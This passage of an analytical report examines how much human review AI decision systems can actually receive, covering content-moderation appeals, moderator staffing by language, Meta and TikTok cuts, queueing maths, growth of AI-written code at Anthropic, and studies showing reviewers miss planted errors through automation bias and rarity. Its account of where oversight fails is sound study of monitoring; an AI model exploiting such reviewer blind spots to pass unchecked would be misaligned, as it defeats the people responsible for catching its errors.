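| Platform removed the content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
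| Platform left the content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

For TikTok, the rates were 49% for removed content and 63% for content it had left up. The Appeals Centre also found in the user's favour in 7,378 cases without reviewing the content, because the platform had not supplied it. Including those default decisions would raise the overall rate to 88%.

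These rates are weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken. If 2% of a platform's removals were wrong, and wronged users were 50 times as likely to dispute a removal as users who broke the rules, about half of the disputes would succeed. Half would also succeed if 20% of removals were wrong and wronged users were four times as likely to dispute them. Organised complaints distort the sample further. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about content that platforms had left up, most of them concerning hate speech.

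The Appeals Centre's cases are useful for finding where moderation systems fail. The Centre disagreed with TikTok in 83% of disputes about reported hate speech that TikTok had left up. A moderator who rechecked only removals would not see these posts.

### Moderators by language

A platform with thousands of moderators can still have no review capacity in a language that none of them reads. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) uses the DSA reports to compare the number of moderators in each language with the amount that users post in it. It finds that millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages with no human moderators.

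Where a language did have moderators, their number was often out of proportion to the amount of content. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic consistently had fewer moderators per unit of content than English, averaging 55% of the English level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. To review the same share of posts, moderators in these three languages would need to take on nearly twice the workload of English moderators on YouTube and 13 times the workload on X. YouTube assigned proportionally more moderators to other European languages, whereas X mainly prioritised English.

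The headcounts behind such comparisons are rough. Platforms may count a moderator who reads three languages once for each language. Meta lists all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of its moderators who work in Spanish and Portuguese also handle posts from outside the EU. But the errors would have to be large to produce a thirteenfold difference.

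Company statements about languages can also suggest more coverage than they guarantee. TikTok (2023) said it had dedicated moderators for at least one official language of each EU member state. English is an official language of Ireland and Malta, so the statement could be true even if TikTok employed no moderators who read Irish or Maltese.

Software might work well in a language that has few moderators, so a shortage of moderators does not prove that moderation in that language has more errors. Outsiders can rarely check, because platforms do not have to state the language of a moderated post in the DSA database, as Papaevangelou and Votta note, and only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. An audit that sampled each language separately would be more informative than the database or the platforms' figures.

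Some complaints suggest that the software fails in smaller languages. digiQ, a Slovak association that works on online safety, took posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups to the Appeals Centre. Nearly all were hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The Appeals Centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platforms' own rules, yet the platforms had not removed them. digiQ chose the posts, so the figure is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general.

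### The staff cuts at Meta and TikTok

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. The AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders constantly change their tactics. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, so Meta was in effect proposing to divide decisions into tiers by risk.

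Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Its existing methods covered about 80 languages, and the new systems would work in the languages of 98% of people online. These tests are a reason to think that AI can do better than moderators at some tasks, particularly when only a combination of signals reveals a violation. Meta gives the example of someone who logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a person who reviews it separately from the others.

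Meta planned to introduce the systems "over the next few years", once each had consistently outperformed existing methods. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI was doing 50% of the company's content review tasks by June, and that Meta wanted to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. These percentages refer to tasks, not staff as the headline suggests. If the number of tasks stayed the same, people would be left with a fifth of the work they had in June. The deadline is also hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to wait until each system outperformed existing methods, because some may not have done so by December.

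TikTok has been cutting moderators for longer. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that it dismissed 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in the summer of 2025, then 300 in London that August. On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut another 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in the department responsible for moderation and safety in Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. Its count of 3,738 moderators covers the period before those cuts.

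The people at risk in Ireland do more than review posts. In an open letter, their union listed specialists who write the rules, experts in local languages and markets, and staff who deal with child abuse and violent extremism. TikTok needs people like these to decide which answers are right when it tests its software. If they leave, TikTok may become less able both to notice errors and to correct them.

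The cuts are lawful as long as the platforms meet their other duties. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* states that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources, but that qualified staff must keep complaint handling fair.

### Meta's employees and Meta's tests

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their claims that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removes posts it should leave up. They said users find it harder to get mistakes corrected, even when they know somebody at the company. One employee who tried to raise a problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed.

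The size of the cuts is unclear. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, but according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs shrank some teams by half or two-thirds. The bdnews24.com article also cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could mean that Meta made more mistakes, or that more people knew where to report a takedown.

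Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose the AI made 20% fewer mistakes than people in nine-tenths of the test cases, and 50% more in the remaining tenth, which were in languages it handled badly. If people were equally accurate in both groups, the AI would make 13% fewer mistakes overall. An employee who worked on one of the badly handled languages would see moderation get much worse, even though Meta's average was correct.

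A modest increase in the number of decisions could also cancel this advantage. If the 13% refers to the rate of mistakes, an AI that makes 15% more enforcement decisions than people did would make about as many mistakes as they did. Some of the additional decisions would remove harmful posts that people had missed, so users might still be better off. But there would be fewer staff to hear appeals against about the same number of wrong removals.

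Meta compared AI with people, which is the right comparison for deciding who should make the first decision. To decide whether to keep reviewers, Meta would have to compare AI alone with AI whose decisions people check. Moderators who are less accurate than the AI overall might still improve its decisions, as the insurer's reviewers could. Meta seems to accept this for disabled accounts, where it is keeping people involved.

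### Whether moderation got worse

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. Its stated accuracy also fell, from the 99.1% that Euronews (2024) reported in October 2024 to 97.6% for the second half of 2025, which implies that its error rate nearly tripled, from 0.9% to 2.4%.

But TikTok also seems to have changed how it counted at the same time. The older figure covered videos and ads, while TikTok describes the newer one as covering automated enforcement decisions in general. Its removals also quadrupled, from 27.8 million in one half-year to 112 million in the next, which suggests that the newer report may include kinds of content that the older one left out. Those may be harder to judge than videos, and the common template may have required TikTok to use a stricter definition. These changes could have lowered the reported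 accuracy even if TikTok had dismissed no staff.

Even a stable figure would not have shown that the dismissals did no harm. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, says that moderators protect the public from what the algorithms let through. If she is right, the main harm from losing them is more missed violations, which precision does not count. Recall would not show the increase either if TikTok counts only the violations that somebody found. The number of appeals could also fall just because users had learned that nobody answers them.

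TikTok could find out by drawing random samples of posts from before and after each round of cuts, including posts it left up, and having people judge them without seeing the original decision. Because it cut staff in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain at different times, it could also compare languages that had just lost moderators with those that had not yet lost them. The samples would need to be large because few posts break the rules, but TikTok already has the posts and the dates. Meta could answer its employees more quickly by publishing its 13% result separately for each language and type of violation, along with the number of decisions it tested.

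## Working out review load and review capacity

An organisation that wants to tie volume to review has to know how much work its reviewers face and how much they can do. Naito writes the condition for genuine review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of decisions that need human review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is review capacity. If the review load, *V* × *L*, exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some decisions or give each too little time.

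### Measuring the load

*V* depends on the kind of cap. For the hypothetical insurer, it is a million claims a month if people review every claim, 40,000 if they review only the high-risk 4%, and the size of the sample if they audit a sample. The insurer also has to add any other work the same people do, such as handling complaints and cases the AI system refers to them.

To find *L*, the insurer can time a few hundred reviews and take the mean. The median would be misleading, because a few long cases can take up much of the day. Suppose 95% of claims take four minutes to check and 5% take 44 minutes. The mean is six minutes, but the median is four. An insurer that planned with the median would expect its 4,800 reviewer hours to cover 72,000 claims, but checking that many would take 7,200 hours.

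The time has to include all the work that a review leads to. Suppose the insurer's six minutes cover only reading the claim and judging the decision. Reviewers ask a senior colleague for a second opinion on 5% of claims, and each second opinion takes 12 minutes of staff time. They reject the AI system's decision on 1.5% of claims, and after each rejection somebody spends 40 minutes settling the claim again, writing to the customer and reporting the fault. Second opinions and rejections each add 0.6 minutes to the average claim, so *L* is 7.2 minutes, and the reviewers can handle 40,000 claims a month instead of 48,000.

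An audit can take much more time per case. If two people decide each sampled claim from scratch, at 20 minutes each, the insurer's whole capacity covers only 7,200 claims.

Naito divides *L* into triage (working out what kind of statement the AI has made, and so how to check it), judgment (checking it) and response (the work that follows). Naito argues that a more accurate AI reduces only the time for judgment, and that response does not shrink, since it grows with the number of outputs that reviewers accept. That is plausible in a hospital, where an accepted output may mean revising a patient's treatment plan. It is less plausible for the insurer, which has little left to do once a reviewer confirms a payment. Most of the insurer's follow-up work comes from errors, so a more accurate system would reduce it.

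Past records show how long reviewers took, which may be less than they needed. If the insurer's staff have been rushing, a plan based on their timesheets will keep them rushing. Naito suggests plotting daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, separately for each type of task, and keeping the workload safely below the point where errors start to rise.

The insurer could also predict *L* from things it can count, such as the number of documents in a claim. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, in which examination took longer when an applicant claimed more separate inventions or features. If the insurer's customers start using AI to write longer claims, such a forecast would show the load rising even if the number of claims stays the same.

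### Measuring the capacity

The insurer's figure of 120 productive hours per reviewer already excludes paid time not spent reviewing. Suppose each reviewer has 160 paid hours a month. Leave and sickness take 16 of them on average, breaks take 10, training takes six, and meetings and other duties take eight. A manager who multiplied 40 reviewers by 160 hours would get 6,400 hours, a third more than the insurer has.

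New reviewers add little capacity at first. If a recruit works at half speed in the first month and takes up 30 hours of an experienced colleague's time, the insurer gains 30 hours that month, compared with 120 from a fully trained reviewer. Ten recruits would add 300 hours in their first month, enough for 3,000 six-minute checks. If a quarter of the reviewers leave each year, the insurer has to hire ten people a year to keep a staff of 40.

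Reviewers have to be available when the work arrives and able to do it. If they work only on weekdays, none of the 4,800 hours can be used for a claim that needs an answer on Saturday night. An organisation also cannot add together the hours of people who do different work, such as moderators who read different languages.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Even with accurate figures, the insurer should not plan for *V* × *L* to equal *C*. Claims arrive irregularly, and some take longer to review than others. When claims arrive faster than usual, a queue forms. Reviewers need spare time to clear it, because they cannot save idle minutes from a quieter hour.

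The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, claims that arrive at random at a steady average rate, and review times that vary randomly around a mean of *L* (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). Utilisation, written *ρ*, is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, or *VL*/*C*. On average, a new claim finds *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) claims ahead of it, including the one under review, and each needs *L* minutes. The average wait before review starts is therefore:

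wait = *L* × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)

As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table shows the waits the formula gives for six-minute reviews, and the corresponding waits for a team of 40 who share one queue.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, 40 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 37 seconds |
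| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 14 minutes |

For one reviewer, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% makes the wait almost five times as long. The shared queue is far quicker because a claim waits only when all 40 reviewers are busy. A large team can therefore safely run at a higher utilisation than a small one, but only if any reviewer can take any claim. If each reviewer specialises in one kind of claim, each has a separate queue, and claims wait as long as they would with a single reviewer.

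Waits in real queues are often longer than the table suggests. With the mixture of four-minute and 44-minute claims, the average wait for a single reviewer at 90% utilisation would be 84 minutes instead of 54, because one long claim delays all those behind it. The model also uses the same average arrival rate all month, but an insurer receives more claims after a storm.

Suppose a storm brings in 10,000 extra claims that take 1,000 hours to review. The reviewers can work on these only in the time that ordinary claims leave free. At 80% utilisation, they have 960 spare hours a month and catch up in about a month. At 90% they need about two months, and at 95% more than four, during which another storm may arrive. For a large team, this slow recovery is a stronger reason to keep time free than the waits in the table, which are short.

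A manager can use Little's law to work out waiting time from the size of the backlog and the rate at which reviewers clear cases. By this law, the average number of cases in a queue equals the average rate at which cases pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If 12,000 claims are waiting and reviewers complete 48,000 a month, a new claim will wait about a quarter of a month. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are. Reviewing urgent claims first shortens the wait for those and lengthens it for the rest.

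An audit of paid claims doesn't keep customers waiting, so the insurer can leave less slack in its schedule. But an audit that runs two weeks behind would reveal a faulty software update only after the system had settled about half a million more claims.

### When load grows faster than capacity

Spare time runs out if load keeps growing. In Naito's model, load starts at *W*₀ and grows at a compound annual rate *g*, so after *t* years it is *W*₀(1 + *g*)^*t*. Both parts of the load can grow. If *V* rises by 18% a year and *L* by 10%, load rises by about 30% (1.18 × 1.10 ≈ 1.30). Capacity starts at *C*₀ and grows linearly, as it does when an institution hires the same number of people each year, so after *t* years it is *C*₀(1 + *at*).

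Let *s* be the initial ratio of capacity to load, *C*₀/*W*₀, which is greater than 1 if the institution starts with time to spare. Load catches up with capacity when (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*). Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*t* × ln(1 + *g*) = ln(*s*) + ln(1 + *at*)

The left side rises in a straight line. The right side starts higher but flattens out, because the logarithm of a steadily growing number grows more and more slowly. As long as *g* is positive, the two sides must therefore meet, whatever the values of *s* and *a*.

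If capacity does not grow, the last term is zero and the time left is ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*). Doubling capacity at the start replaces *s* with 2*s*, which adds ln(2)/ln(1 + *g*) to that time. At 30% growth, the added time is 0.693/0.262, which gives Naito's figure of 2.6 years.

The insurer's high-risk claims need 4,000 of its 4,800 reviewer hours, so *s* is 1.2. If this load grew by 30% a year, it would exceed the present staff's capacity in about eight months. Hiring four reviewers a year would delay this to 13 months, and immediately doubling the staff to 80 would delay it to three years and four months. To keep up permanently, the insurer would have to expand its staff by 30% a year, and after ten years it would need about 550 reviewers.

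The mathematics is certain, but it applies only while compound growth continues, and nobody has measured whether *L* is growing. Naito's evidence of compound growth is limited and comes from institutions that cannot choose their volume. Researchers who adopted large language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background, but Naito points out that these were one-off increases.

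Naito's simulation therefore relies on assumed ranges. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year and the time per case by 10% to 40%, and initial utilisation was between 10% and 50%. In the median of 100,000 runs, load first exceeded capacity in year five with hiring and training alone, and in year eight with Naito's full design. The full design adds the limit on each person's submissions and the burden on long or complex ones. It delayed the overload by a median of three years, and by one to four years in the middle half of the runs.

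The gain depends heavily on how long the burden on complex submissions keeps working. Applicants may learn to write submissions that score as simple but still take a long time to review. If they do so within about six years, the design outlasts hiring and training in fewer than half of the runs, however well it works at first. In a pessimistic case, where the burden initially halves the load but has no effect after five years, the median gain is zero, and hiring alone outlasts the full design more often than the reverse. Naito thinks applicants with AI might learn to write such submissions in only a year or two.

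Two other assumptions change the result as much. If volume grows by no more than 5% a year, the median gain is again zero. If volume grows but the time per case does not, a limit on submissions alone keeps load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. An institution should therefore find out whether *L* is rising before it adopts anything more complex than a limit on submissions.

Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. Its quantities have not been fitted to records from any patent office, court or journal, so the three years follow from the assumed ranges and are not a forecast for any of these institutions.

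### Software at Anthropic

Software companies have recently seen much faster growth than Naito assumes. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its code in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to describe its busiest day. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

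Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average, which means growth of about 73% a month over three and a half months. If people had to review every change and each took the same time, doubling the number of reviewers at Anthropic would cover less than six weeks of growth. Salesforce, which has 15,000 engineers, reports slower growth: the number of changes merged per developer was 88.1% higher in July than a year earlier. At that rate, doubling the review time available per developer would cover 13 months of growth.

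Anthropic expects the growth to continue, because each bottleneck it removes "immediately leads to a further increase" in the code it produces. Naito's model assumes that load grows independently of capacity. If adding capacity increases the load, as Anthropic describes, hiring reviewers helps for even less time than the formula predicts.

Merged changes are a poor measure of human review load, however. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that Claude has become the "primary creator and reviewer" of the company's code, and that reviews had to grow along with the code to avoid becoming a bottleneck. A sevenfold or twelvefold rise in merges therefore does not mean that engineers are reading seven or twelve times as much code. To work out its human review load, Anthropic would have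 to count the changes that a person still needs to review and measure how long each review takes.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that supervision is taking up employees' time. It concludes that human attention now limits what the company's AI agents can produce. By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, so an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend only ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

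Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, gives the period as six months and describes meta-work as managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. The figure shows that people are spending more of their sessions managing agents, but it can't be used for *V* × *L* in the inequality, because only some meta-work is review and a share of sessions is not a share of working hours.

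Agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Neely points out that this includes the hours after an employee has gone home, so it isn't all delay from an overloaded queue. To measure that delay, Anthropic would have to count only the time when somebody was at work and busy with something else.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming they read 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by team, including 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineering figure is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week just reading would cover about 9% of the output and have no time left to check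 any of it.

Much of that output may not need a reader, since agents write intermediate notes and discarded drafts as well as finished code. A company can reduce its review load considerably by deciding which outputs people must check. If the finance team had to check only a quarter of what its agents write, and checking took about twice as long as reading, the team could keep up, although the work would still fill more than half of a 40-hour week.

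## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The hypothetical insurer can check 48,000 claims a month, but the number of errors its reviewers find also depends on their detection rate. If those claims contain 480 errors, reviewers who detect 90% of errors would catch 432, and reviewers who detect 30% would catch 144. A cap based only on reviewers' hours would allow the same volume of AI decisions in both cases.

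Even experts can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether these were false statements or omissions.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,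 the figures were 82% and 46%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the numbers may not hold in a clinic. The experiment also compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. A small pilot study from the University of Nottingham included that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten people read mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

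The insurer's reviewers may have the same problem if they see the AI system's decision before they read the claim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view first, although this would take longer than confirming a decision. General training in AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones.

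Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch for something that rarely happens. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An insurance claim does too, so Mackworth's figures may not apply to claims reviewers. The insurer could find out by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

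People also miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening were found by all six.

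The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since people should try harder with apparently real patients. Many laboratory experiments, listed in *The message matters*, have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rarer.

If the prevalence effect applies to claims, the insurer's reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as its AI system improves. If the insurer measured its detection rate when 1% of decisions were wrong, that figure may be too high once only 0.1% are wrong.

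Adding reviewers to each case does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A vote corrects individual slips but not a bias that most voters share. The insurer would do better to investigate a claim whenever either of two reviewers objects, though it would then have more false alarms.

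### Time per case

The patent research by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman that Naito cites is among the better evidence that review time matters. US examiners became more lenient after promotions that gave them fewer hours per application, even though their added experience should have made it easier to find reasons to refuse weak applications.

Rushed examiners may lean towards granting because they need grounds for a refusal. The insurer's reviewers have a similar incentive, since they can confirm a decision immediately, but rejecting one creates 40 minutes of further work. If they are short of time, they will probably confirm more of the AI system's decisions, including the wrong ones.

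The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of very fast review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had selected the claims, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report. Customers sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed. At 1.2 seconds a claim, the hypothetical insurer's 40 reviewers could sign off more than 14 million claims a month without having time to read any of them.

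### People who oversee AI agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write software (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched the agents work and mostly reviewed the finished code. To save time, they assumed an agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar technology, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

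Not everyone took these shortcuts, and one developer reported reading every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews are poor evidence of how common each shortcut is. The interviews do suggest that review takes longer than a single reading, because when developers asked an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else.

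Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied whether people fix wrong code that passes its tests. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks, with a coding agent to write each function. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%).

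| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code.

In nine out of ten cases, participants did some additional checking, so a manager who looked only at activity logs would have thought the oversight was good. But many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. Some participants reran the supplied example, while others asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Participants could expose that defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, but not by testing a cancelled charge.

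Participants' confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair, so the gap does not show how many more defects people would find with more time.

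Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A recent failure may also have made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the failure and the hidden defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence, though consistent with the prevalence effect.

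The 39% could be too high or too low for professional work. One participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a hidden or visible defect, and reviewers would probably miss more if defects were rare.

Mitchell and colleagues list several easily measured signs that review is deteriorating. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving as many as before, disagree with the AI less often as the day goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since reviewers will also disagree less if the AI system has improved. They are also easy to manipulate. If the insurer required six minutes per claim, a reviewer could leave a claim open for six minutes without reading it.

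### Seeding known errors

The insurer can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors among the ordinary claims and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine audits.

The insurer could start with errors from its own records, such as those behind successful complaints. Two experienced people would first independently confirm that each decision was wrong. The insurer should include errors that reviewers once missed, as the hospital study did. Some of that study's mammograms were taken a year or two before the patient's diagnosis, when a radiologist had read them as normal even though the cancer was visible in retrospect.

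The seeded errors have to be rare enough that reviewers work as usual. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 48,000 random claims contain about 480 real errors, and adding 100 seeded ones would raise the error rate only to 1.2%. If 0.1% were wrong, there would be only about 48 real errors, and 100 seeded ones would triple the rate, so the insurer would have to spread the test over several months.

Reviewers can know that tests take place, but they must not be able to tell which claims are tests. Evans and colleagues gave each inserted mammogram a fictitious name, number and history, and blocked it from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before then. The insurer would likewise have to make sure its test claims never trigger a payment or a letter to a customer.

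Instant feedback can also distort the measurement. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label images of blood cells, a fifth of which were cancerous. They mixed in test images and told participants the right answer after each one. When a fifth of the test images were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half were, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The insurer could therefore use frequent test errors with feedback to make reviewers more alert. To measure how they perform in an ordinary month, however, it should use few test errors and give the feedback after the test.

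Suppose the reviewers find 75 of 100 seeded errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 75%, but another 100 errors might give a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the share of seeded errors found, *n* is the number seeded and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.75 and *n* = 100, the formula gives (0.769 ± 0.087)/1.038, or 66% to 82%. If reviewers found 300 of 400 errors, the range would narrow to 71%–79%.

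The formula assumes that whether one seeded error is caught is independent of whether the others are. If a few weak reviewers account for most of the misses, or many of the seeded errors are alike, the true uncertainty is greater. The test also cannot rank individual reviewers, because each of the 40 would see only two or three seeded errors.

The insurer can find out whether its reviewers are rushed by repeating the test with more time per claim. It would randomly divide the seeded errors between normal days, with six minutes a claim, and slower days, with 15 minutes, keeping errors equally rare on both. If reviewers found 75 of 100 errors on normal days and 90 of 100 on slower days, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25. If they found only 76 on the slower days, the insurer should look for other causes of missed errors, such as poor training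 or missing documents. Repeating the test at several workloads would help the insurer set a maximum load per reviewer, as Reid and colleagues recommend.

Slower review can catch fewer errors overall, even when the extra time improves detection. At 15 minutes a claim, the insurer's 4,800 hours cover 19,200 claims. If those claims are a random sample with a 1% error rate, reviewers who catch 90% of errors would find 173. At six minutes a claim, they would cover 48,000 claims and find 360 errors if they caught 75%. The longer review makes more sense for claims that the insurer has promised to check individually because a missed error would be severe. To keep that promise, it has to hire more reviewers or give its AI system fewer of those claims.

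### Correcting the observed error rate

The share of decisions that reviewers reject is not the AI system's true error rate, because reviewers miss some errors and reject some correct decisions. Let *p* be the true error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reject. The share they reject, *q*, is then:

*q* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

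Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

Suppose the insurer's reviewers reject 600 of 48,000 randomly selected claims, so *q* is 1.25%. With a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true error rate is (0.0125 − 0.005)/(0.75 − 0.005), or about 1.0%. Of the 600 rejections, about 362 are real errors and 238 are false alarms, and the reviewers missed about 121 other errors. An insurer that corrected only for the misses would divide 1.25% by 0.75 and get about 1.7%, which is much too high.

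When errors are rare, the estimated error rate usually depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. The insurer's estimate would be 1.1% with a detection rate of 66% and 0.9% with a rate of 82%, the two ends of its interval. But the estimate would fall to 0.3% if the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.5%, and rise to 1.4% if it were 0.2%. A small mistake in measuring false alarms could therefore determine whether the insurer appears to be within its error limit.

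The insurer can largely avoid this problem by asking senior colleagues to recheck all 600 rejected claims. If they confirm 360 errors, the insurer can divide 360 by the detection rate to get 480 errors, or 1.0% of the sample, without estimating the false-alarm rate. The result still depends on the detection rate and on the senior colleagues being right. If the detection rate is lower, an audit must sample more decisions to support the same limit.

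### When seeded errors are easier than real ones

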